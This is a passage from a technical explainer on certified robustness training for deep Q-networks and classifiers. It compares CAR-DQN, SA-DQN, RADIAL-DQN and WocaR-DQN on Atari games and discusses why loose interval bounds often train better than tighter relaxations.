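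and therefore $\|Q-Q^*\|_\infty \le \|Q-\mathcal{T}Q\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$. A small largest Bellman error keeps every score close to the truth. Li and colleagues prove that an average Bellman error gives no such control in general. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100 when γ = 0.99, so keeping every score within 0.5 requires a largest Bellman error of 0.005. Nobody can check that over all possible frames, which leaves the result as a motivation for the loss and not a certificate for a trained agent.

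### From the largest error to a training loss

Li and colleagues turn this into a loss for CAR-DQN (consistent adversarial robust DQN) in three steps. They first write the largest error as a search over states $s$ and, around each one, over perturbed observations $\hat s$:

$$\sup_{s,a}\; d(s,a) \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \left| \mathcal{T}Q(\hat s,a) - Q(\hat s,a) \right|$$

Here $d(s,a)$ is how often the agent visits state $s$ and takes action $a$. Computing the target $\mathcal{T}Q(\hat s,a)$ would require a transition from $\hat s$, but the environment only moves from the true state $s$. CAR-DQN therefore uses the target for $s$ instead, which gives the error $|\mathcal{T}Q(s,a) - Q(\hat s,a)|$. If the environment's rewards and transitions are smooth, this substitution changes the loss by at most a constant times ε.

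The remaining step replaces the search over all states with a weighted sum over a training batch. Let $e_i = \max_{\hat s} |y_i - Q(\hat s,a_i)|$ be the worst error for transition $i$, with the usual target $y_i$. The loss is

$$\sum_i \alpha_i e_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i/\lambda)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j/\lambda)}$$

For errors of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 with λ = 1, the weights are 0.11, 0.16 and 0.73, and the loss is 1.55, compared with a plain average of 0.87. As λ approaches 0, only the largest error counts, and as λ grows, the loss approaches the average.

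As with SA-DQN, one version searches for the inner maximum with PGD, and the other bounds it with IBP, using whichever end of the certified interval is further from the target.

The IBP version of CAR-DQN closely resembles the first part of RADIAL's strict-bound loss, which did badly on every game. CAR-DQN leaves out the second part, which penalises any change in the scores of the other actions. By flattening every score, this extra penalty may have led the strict-bound agents to simple policies, though other training details also differ.

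### CAR-DQN against the earlier methods

Li and colleagues trained the agents for 4.5 million steps, starting from the plain DQN of Zhang and colleagues, and evaluated them at 1/255 over 50 episodes. On Pong, every robustly trained agent scored 21.0 with and without attacks. Their certification rates were 1.000 for the relaxation version of SA-DQN, 0.986 for the relaxation version of CAR-DQN, 0.979 for WocaR-DQN and 0.898 for RADIAL-DQN.

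In the table below, the RADIAL rows for Freeway and Road Runner come from Oikarinen and colleagues' evaluation, and the CAR-DQN relaxation rows for those games come from Li and colleagues' tests of their loss. WocaR-DQN is listed for BankHeist.

| Game | Agent | Natural reward | Reward under 10-step PGD | Action certification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | Plain DQN | 1,317.2 | 22.2 | 0 |
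| | SA-DQN, PGD | 1,248.8 | 965.8 | 0 |
| | CAR-DQN, PGD | 1,307.0 | 1,243.2 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN, relaxation | 1,236.0 | 1,232.2 | 0.991 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 1,341.8 | 1,341.8 | 0.982 |
| | WocaR-DQN | 1,315.0 | 1,312.0 | 0.987 |
| | CAR-DQN, relaxation | 1,349.6 | 1,347.6 | 0.974 |
| Freeway | Plain DQN | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN, PGD | 33.6 | 23.4 | 0.250 |
| | CAR-DQN, PGD | 34.0 | 33.7 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN, relaxation | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1.000 |
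| | RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.35 | 0.998 |
| | CAR-DQN, relaxation | 33.3 | 33.2 | 0.981 |
| Road Runner | Plain DQN | 41,492 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN, PGD | 33,380 | 20,482 | 0 |
| | CAR-DQN, PGD | 49,700 | 43,286 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN, relaxation | 46,372 | 44,960 | 0.819 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 0.994 |
| | CAR-DQN, relaxation | 49,500 | 48,230 | 0.947 |

CAR-DQN has only a small advantage over other agents trained with relaxations. Its lead over RADIAL-DQN on BankHeist is about the size of the standard errors, and on Freeway the two are level. On Road Runner it scores about 3,300 more than SA-DQN under attack, but the standard errors are 1,648 and 1,152, so the gap could be due to chance. Its certification rate is below RADIAL-DQN's on all three games in the table.

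The clearest gain is among agents trained with PGD. Under attack on Road Runner, CAR-DQN's PGD version earned more than twice as much reward as SA-DQN's, and it came close to CAR-DQN's relaxation version on every game. So with this loss, the relaxation was not needed to withstand PGD at 1/255, but it was needed for certificates, because the PGD version's certification rate is zero throughout. Since that version was both trained and tested with PGD, a stronger attack could reveal weaknesses that this comparison misses.

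Training took about 27 hours for SA-DQN, 12 for RADIAL-DQN, 20 for WocaR-DQN and 14 for CAR-DQN. WocaR-DQN took two thirds longer than RADIAL-DQN here, but only slightly longer in Liang and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues reimplemented WocaR-DQN because the official code prepares the game frames differently.

### Which part of the loss does the work

Li and colleagues tested the theory by training with different ways of combining errors. These are the rewards under PGD at 1/255:

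| Loss | Freeway | BankHeist | Road Runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Bellman error | 0.0 | 27.0 | 0 |
| Average of worst-case errors (λ = ∞) | 30.9 | 1,316.0 | 36,760 |
| Weighted worst-case errors (λ = 1) | 33.2 | 1,356.5 | 48,230 |
| Largest worst-case error only (λ = 0) | 31.5 | 1,288.5 | 24,540 |

Most of the benefit comes from matching the target at every perturbed observation, and emphasizing large errors adds a smaller improvement. The loss in the second row searches the perturbation set around each state but averages over the batch, and its agents are already robust. Li and colleagues present the first and third rows as evidence that robustness requires the largest error, but the third loss also includes that search. The first appears to use only clean observations, since its agents do no better than a plain DQN. Using only the single largest error halves the reward on Road Runner,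 which Li and colleagues attribute to wasted samples. Values of λ from 0.5 to 10 gave similar results on that game.

They also tried the squared error. On Freeway it gave a reward of 21.8 without an attack and 21.7 with one, almost exactly the same as RADIAL's strict-bound agent, which may ignore the screen.

During training, CAR-DQN's reward curves with and without PGD attacks nearly overlap on all four games, across five random seeds. Li and colleagues read this as support for the consistency assumption. The overlap shows that PGD attacks rarely change the agent's behaviour in a way that lowers reward, but this can also be true of a mediocre policy. For example, SA-DQN's relaxation version scores 30.0 on Freeway with and without the attack, 4 points below the PGD version of CAR-DQN.

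### Is the greedy action the right label?

WocaR-DQN includes SA-DQN's penalty, which treats the network's current greedy action as the correct label even when another action is better. Li and colleagues saw natural reward decline for SA-DQN on BankHeist, and it also declined for WocaR-DQN on that game and for RADIAL-DQN on Road Runner.

CAR-DQN's loss contains no such label. Suppose the agent takes an action whose true value is 9, but the network scores it at 10.2. The target is near 9, and the loss pulls the score down at every observation in the set. This introduces its own bias by training the network to give every perturbed observation the value of the true state. If the true value changes with the observation, even a perfect $Q^*$ would have a positive loss, and training would reduce differences between scores that should differ. This matters little for perturbations of one brightness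 step in Atari, but it could matter for a robot whose inputs have larger errors.

The loss also covers only the action the agent took in each stored transition, so no term directly prevents an attacker from raising the score of an action the agent seldom tries. CAR-DQN's certification rates of 0.947 to 0.986 suggest that the learned scores are usually stable for those actions too, but such an attack could still succeed at the uncertified steps.

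## Why looser bounds can train better, and when they cost reward

Zhang and colleagues computed SA-DQN's penalty with IBP+backward because they thought plain IBP was too inaccurate and unstable for training. RADIAL-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN all train on plain IBP bounds. They take less time than SA-DQN and, at a radius of 1/255, match or beat its reward on most games. Researchers had already seen the same pattern in image classifiers, where networks trained on interval bounds are often easier to certify than networks trained on tighter ones.

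### What a loose bound adds to the loss

A training loss that uses a certified margin equals the true worst-case loss plus a gap that is never negative. Gradient descent can lower this sum by shrinking only the gap, even in a state where the action is already safe.

For the two-action network at (1, 0) with a radius of 0.25, both ReLUs are always on, the true worst-case margin is 1.0, and the IBP lower bound is 0.5. Suppose training changes the second hidden unit from $x_1 - x_2$ to $1 - x_2$. The scores at (1, 0) are still 2.5 and 1. The IBP bound rises to 0.75, so the loss falls, but the true margin drops to 0.75. It drops because the second score no longer depends on $x_1$. In the old network, $x_1$ raised both scores equally, so changing it did not affect the difference between them.

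For two layers with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ and no undecided ReLUs, the amount that each method subtracts from the margin at the centre is

$$\text{IBP: } \epsilon \sum_j \big(|W_2|\,|W_1|\big)_j, \qquad \text{exact: } \epsilon \sum_j \big|W_2 W_1\big|_j$$

where $j$ runs over the inputs. The sums were 4 and 2 in the old network, and both are 3 in the new one. They agree only when all paths from an input to the margin have the same sign, so that nothing cancels. Training on interval bounds therefore favours networks without cancellation, and it also favours small weights, since halving both layers cuts both sums to a quarter.

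A classifier can still label inputs correctly when training on the bound shrinks its scores, because only their relative sizes decide the label. A Q-network's scores also have to match discounted rewards, so the temporal-difference loss counteracts the shrinking, and any that remains makes the Q-values less accurate.

Linear relaxations lose accuracy only at undecided ReLUs, so training on them pushes units towards being always on or always off. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network whose only trainable weight is $w$. One of its outputs is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)+1$, with $x$ between −1 and 1. For $w$ between −1 and 1, the ReLU is undecided and the true minimum of the output is always 1. Fast-Lin's lower bound is $(1+w^2)/2$, which is only 0.5 at $w = 0$. Gradient ascent on that bound moves $w$ to 1 or −1, which makes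 the unit linear or constant, respectively, but leaves the true minimum unchanged.

### Tighter bounds, worse training

Jovanović and colleagues trained classifiers with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. They measured each relaxation's tightness on a normally trained network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. The other columns give the certified accuracy, in percent, of convolutional networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (photographs), at a radius of 0.3 for the first two and 8/255 for the others.

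| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| IBP+backward | 2.15 | 75.4 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | out of memory |

The hybrid box (hBox) keeps exact formulas for linear layers and for ReLUs that are always on, but gives only a range for each ReLU that could be on or off, as IBP does. It is provably tighter than IBP on every network. In the study, IBP did worse than another method in only one comparison, against IBP+backward on a fully connected FashionMNIST network (40.4 vs. 41.1).

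This ranking could not occur with a perfect optimiser. Because hBox is tighter than IBP, it certifies at least as many images for any given weights, including those for which IBP certifies the most. Its best possible result is therefore at least as good as IBP's, but training with hBox did not find weights that good.

The ranking could still partly reflect the certification step, which used a different relaxation for each network. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, removed that difference by checking every network with the same branch-and-bound verifier. IBP still came first with ordinary gradient training on a small network, but its lead over CROWN on MNIST grew from 1.2 points at a radius of 0.1 to 10.5 points at 0.3.

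### Continuity and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues argue that tighter relaxations can train worse because of two properties. The first is discontinuity, meaning that the bounds can jump as the weights change. CROWN is discontinuous because it switches the slope of its lower line between 0 and 1. For the one-unit output above, CROWN's lower bound is 1 when $w$ is at or below 0 and equals $w$ when $w$ is between 0 and 1, so the bound jumps from 1 to 0 as $w$ rises past zero. At $w = 0.1$, following the gradient increases $w$, and the bound reaches 1 only when $w$ does. Decreasing $w$ by 0.1 would also raise the bound to 1, but the gradient does not reflect the jump.

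hBox jumps too. If an output is the difference between two identical units $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)$, its true value is always 0. hBox bounds it below by $-1-w$ while the units are undecided, and by 0 once they are always on, at $w = 1$. Gradient ascent on the bound lowers $w$ and so moves away from the solution. IBP's bound stays at −2 from there on, which is poor but continuous. IBP and Fast-Lin are continuous for every network.

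The other property, sensitivity, is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ along the gradient, write the output bound as a ratio of polynomials in δ, and take the highest degree as the sensitivity. IBP has sensitivity 1 because its bounds are piecewise linear. Fast-Lin's bound on the one unit, $(1+w^2)/2$, is quadratic because $w$ affects both the line's slope and the input it multiplies. This bound is flat at $w=0$ and rises towards two different end points, so where $w$ finishes depends on where it started.

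The degree grows quickly with depth. For Fast-Lin and CROWN in a network of $L$ layers, counting linear and ReLU layers separately, with $M$ units each, it can reach

$$2 \cdot 3^B M^{B+1}, \qquad B = \lfloor L/2 \rfloor - 1$$

With five layers of 100 units, the formula gives 60,000. This is an upper limit, and a high-degree term with a tiny coefficient is harmless, so the result shows only that the loss can have many local optima.

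All four tighter relaxations have at least one of the two faults, and IBP has neither. This fits the table, but it could be a coincidence, because the five relaxations also differ in many other ways. A better test in the same paper compares two versions of IBP that are deliberately loosened before each ReLU. The first widens every range by ω at both ends. The second widens the ranges by a varying amount that never exceeds ω, so its bounds are always tighter, but they jump as the weights change.

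With ω = 1 on MNIST, ordinary IBP certified 86.8% of images, the continuous version 80.0%, and the version with few jumps 81.8%. The version with the most jumps certified only 57.0%, despite its tighter bounds, and its results varied widely between runs. At ω = 0.01, all versions certified between 85.4% and 86.2%.

Extra looseness therefore made training worse when nothing else changed. IBP trains well despite its looseness because its bounds are easy to optimise. The tighter relaxations were hard to repair. Fixing CROWN's lower slope at 1, for instance, removes the jump at $w = 0$ but creates another at $w = -1$, where the bound goes from −1 to 1 as the unit becomes inactive for every input in the region. None of the modified relaxations that Jovanović and colleagues tried beat IBP.

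### Smoothing the loss

Balauca and colleagues keep the relaxation unchanged and smooth the loss. Gaussian loss smoothing replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over random Gaussian changes to them. In the one-unit example at $w = 0$, about half of the random changes fall on each side of the jump, so the smoothed bound is about 0.5 and the jump becomes a steep slope.

They estimate this slope in two ways. Policy gradients with parameter-based exploration (PGPE) evaluates the loss at pairs of opposite random changes to the weights and moves towards the better of each pair, without ever differentiating the bound. They used 256 perturbed networks per step, which limits the method to small networks. Randomised gradient smoothing (RGS) averages the ordinary gradients at two perturbed copies and runs up to 40 times faster.

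Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS can miss a jump in the bound. With a noise level of 0.1, the smoothed bound at $w = 0$ has slope −3.5, but the unsmoothed bound's gradient is 0 on one side and 1 on the other, so the average is 0.5, which has the wrong sign. RGS still worked well in practice.

CROWN trained with PGPE beat IBP at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it certified 38.95% of images, against 37.69% for IBP trained with ordinary gradients. At 8/255, IBP still certified more, 25.72% against 22.19%. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large radii need IBP's stronger regularisation. IBP did worse with PGPE than with ordinary gradients, so PGPE is a weaker optimiser that still helps relaxations with rough losses.

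On a five-layer network at radius 2/255, IBP certified 45.36% of CIFAR-10 images, CROWN with ordinary gradients 53.16%, and CROWN with RGS 54.91%. Most of the improvement over IBP came from the tighter relaxation rather than from smoothing. Whether looser bounds train better therefore depends on the setting, and at a small radius a tighter bound can do better. But plain IBP on a seven-layer network reached 55.99%, and Balauca and colleagues found that CROWN needed too much compute to run on a network that large. With a fixed compute budget, an engineer could do as well by training a larger network with IBP.

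### Small boxes and the state of certified training in 2026

Another remedy gives up soundness during training. SABR, which Melis and colleagues describe, runs an attack and then computes interval bounds over a small box next to the attacked point. The box is only part of the perturbation set, so the bounds are not guaranteed to hold for the whole set. A separate verifier supplies that guarantee after training.

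In the two-action network at radius 0.6, the true worst-case margin is 0.3, and IBP over the whole set gives a lower bound of −0.7. One of the worst observations is (1.6, −0.6). A box with a fifth of the original radius, placed in that corner, has its centre at (1.48, −0.48). IBP on this box gives $Q(a_1)$ ≥ 2.26 and $Q(a_2)$ ≤ 2.20, so the margin is at least 0.06. This is much closer to the true margin, and the loss built on it regularises the network much less.

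MTL-IBP mixes the loss under a PGD attack with the IBP loss. Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, keeps the IBP loss but replaces the attack loss with distillation. The network learns to match its output on an attacked image to an adversarially trained teacher's output on the clean image. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a seven-layer ReLU network.

| Training method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
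|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 35.34 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |

At 2/255, weakening the interval regularisation raised clean and certified accuracy by about 10 percentage points each. At 8/255, it raised clean accuracy but left certified accuracy almost the same as with plain IBP. SortNet, a specialised architecture without ReLUs, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255.

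Training still needs some IBP loss. AD-CERT's teacher for perturbations of 2/255 classified 88.67% of clean images correctly, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each. On a harder dataset, Melis and colleagues tried weights for the IBP loss from 0.05 down to 0.0005. As the weight fell, clean accuracy kept rising, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply. The best classifiers of 2026 therefore give the loosest bound a small weight in training and use much tighter bounds for certification.

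### What the bounds cost in Q-learning

The two kinds of bound have been in use side by side on the same four Atari games. These are the reported training times in hours:

| Reported by | Plain DQN | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | WocaR-DQN | CAR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 15 | 50 | | | |
| Liang and colleagues | | 35 | 17 | 18 | |
| Li and colleagues | | 27 | 12 | 20 | 14 |

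Only comparisons within a row mean much, because the machines and implementations differ. Zhang and colleagues trained for 6 million steps, and Li and colleagues for 4.5 million on identical hardware. Oikarinen and colleagues say RADIAL needs 2 to 10 times less computation than earlier methods. In the two direct comparisons with SA-DQN, it needed 2.1 and 2.25 times less, near the bottom of that range.

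Li and colleagues' times also exclude the 6 million steps of ordinary training that produced the starting network for every method. If that took about 15 hours, as Zhang and colleagues' figure suggests, the totals would be roughly 42 hours for SA-DQN and 27 for RADIAL-DQN, a ratio of 1.6. This ratio doesn't isolate the bound's effect on training time either, because RADIAL-DQN learned from batches of 128 transitions, while the other three methods used 16 or 32.

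### Training at a larger radius

Bounds get looser as the radius grows, so if loose bounds lower reward, the effect should be clearest at large training radii. Li and colleagues trained RADIAL-DQN and CAR-DQN on Road Runner at three radii and attacked every agent with 10-step PGD.

| Agent | Training radius | Natural reward | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 3/255 | PGD, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL-DQN | 1/255 | 46,224 | 45,990 | 42,162 | 23,248 |
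| CAR-DQN | 1/255 | 49,398 | 49,456 | 28,588 | 15,592 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 3/255 | 34,656 | 35,094 | 35,082 | 32,770 |
| CAR-DQN | 3/255 | 47,348 | 46,284 | 43,578 | 27,060 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 5/255 | 35,160 | 36,158 | 36,732 | 34,826 |
| CAR-DQN | 5/255 | 42,545 | 43,230 | 37,845 | 39,235 |

RADIAL's natural reward falls by a quarter when the training radius rises from 1/255 to 3/255, then stays level when the radius rises again. Over the same two increases, CAR-DQN's natural reward falls by 4% and then another 10%. CAR-DQN earns more than RADIAL at all three radii when the agents are attacked at the radius they trained for, but RADIAL does better under larger attacks. The RADIAL agent trained at 1/255 keeps over 90% of its reward under attack at 3/255, while the CAR-DQN agent loses more than 40%.

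Li and colleagues argue that RADIAL's loss is the stronger constraint, which lowers natural reward but helps against attacks beyond the training radius. They attribute its strength to the loose interval bounds and the required margin between actions.

The first reason makes sense in principle. In the two-action network, interval bounds at a radius of 0.25 give the same margin as exact bounds at 0.5, so training on them requires robustness at twice the radius. But CAR-DQN also trains on interval bounds, so looseness alone cannot explain why the two agents differ.

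Unlike CAR-DQN's loss, RADIAL's also uses those bounds to limit the scores of actions the agent didn't take. An attacker can raise these scores more when the radius is larger.

Stronger constraints don't explain everything either. When Li and colleagues varied RADIAL's margin on Road Runner, natural reward was 14,678 with the margin at a quarter of the lead, 46,224 at half and 3,992 at three quarters. Oikarinen and colleagues had found the same pattern, so the surprisingly poor result at the smallest margin was probably not an unlucky run.

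### Swapping the solver, and swapping only the bound

CAR-DQN offers a cleaner test, because its PGD and interval versions share the same loss. At the training radius of 1/255 the two versions earned similar rewards, with and without an attack. Their rewards under stronger PGD attacks are very different:

| Game | PGD version, 3/255 | IBP version, 3/255 | PGD version, 5/255 | IBP version, 5/255 |
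|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 16.8 | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 25.8 | 32.3 | 3.8 | 27.6 |
| BankHeist | 908 | 1,332 | 83 | 1,191 |
| Road Runner | 25,740 | 28,588 | 2,574 | 15,592 |

This is the best evidence in Q-learning that overestimating the worst case adds robustness, and doing so at 1/255 barely reduced natural reward. However, the solver was not the only difference, because the PGD version used SA-DQN's training settings and the interval version had its own. The gap also depends on the attack. Under MinBest at 5/255, the PGD version scored higher than the interval version on Road Runner (23,218 to 21,102).

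The comparison is between a search and a bound, so it doesn't show whether a tighter bound would have done better than IBP. Comparing RADIAL with SA-DQN, which uses IBP+backward, doesn't show this either, because SA-DQN's loss, fixed margin and batch size also differ from RADIAL's. When Li and colleagues raised the radius from 1/255 to 3/255, RADIAL-DQN and CAR-DQN had no certified steps left on any game, while the relaxation version of SA-DQN still had 91% of steps certified on Freeway and 41% on BankHeist. WocaR-DQN, which trains on interval bounds but includes SA-DQN's penalty, had 15% and 9%. SA-DQN's results may be due to its tighter bound or to its penalty, because WocaR-DQN was the only interval-trained agent with any certified steps left and it shares that penalty.

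Training with a robust loss does not always produce certificates, although Li and colleagues write that theirs can guarantee robustness at the training radius. On Road Runner, the CAR-DQN agent they trained at 1/255 for this comparison had certificates for only 76% of its steps, while another agent with the same loss had them for 94.7%.

Zhang and colleagues' worry about instability has some support. Li and colleagues saw unstable training curves for CAR-DQN, RADIAL-DQN and WocaR-DQN, and list loose interval bounds among the possible causes. The other possible causes they list are RADIAL's large batches, WocaR's small batches and inaccurate worst-case estimates, and CAR-DQN's use of one loss for both natural and robust training.

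To separate these causes, an experimenter would have to train several agents with IBP and several with IBP+backward, keeping the loss, starting network, batch size and radius schedule the same. The weight of the robust loss would need separate tuning for each bound, because a looser bound gives a larger loss, so the same weight would regularise the IBP agents more heavily. The classifier results suggest that the tighter bound has a fair chance of doing better at a radius of 1/255, because CROWN did best at small radii.

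### Sets of actions for continuous control

A robot with continuous joint torques has no list of scores to compare. Set-based training passes a whole set of observations through the policy network and trains on the set of actions that comes out, for example by adding a measure of the set's size to the ordinary loss. A common way to represent such a set is a zonotope, a centre $c$ plus a list of vectors $g_i$, called generators:

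$$\left\{\, c + \sum_i \beta_i g_i \;:\; -1 \le \beta_i \le 1 \,\right\}$$

A linear layer multiplies the centre and every generator by its weights, which is exact. An undecided ReLU scales its unit's entries by the slope $u/(u-l)$, shifts the centre and adds one new generator to cover the approximation error. Each coefficient $\beta_i$ keeps the same meaning in later layers, so the set preserves information about which quantities vary together.

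Suppose a robot's position $s$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and its policy uses two ReLUs to compute the correction $-s = \mathrm{ReLU}(-s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s)$. The next position, $s$ plus the correction, is exactly 0. With $s = 0.5\beta_1$, the zonotope for the correction is $-0.5\beta_1 - 0.125\beta_2 + 0.125\beta_3$. Its half-width is 0.75, wider than the exact 0.5 that intervals give. But adding $s$ cancels the $\beta_1$ terms and leaves a half-width of 0.25 for the next position, while intervals give 1.0.

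Penalizing the size of that set would still change a policy that already steers perfectly, because the remaining 0.25 is entirely relaxation error. The zonotope relaxation is equivalent to Fast-Lin, so it is continuous but highly sensitive. In Jovanović and colleagues' classifiers, training with it worked less well than training with IBP. Training on similar bounds gave mixed results on Zhang and colleagues' simulated robots.

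The computation and memory required depend on the network. A robot policy with 128 hidden ReLUs adds at most 128 generators to each set. An Atari Q-network could add up to 22,000, and each generator needs an entry for every unit in the layer it is passing through.
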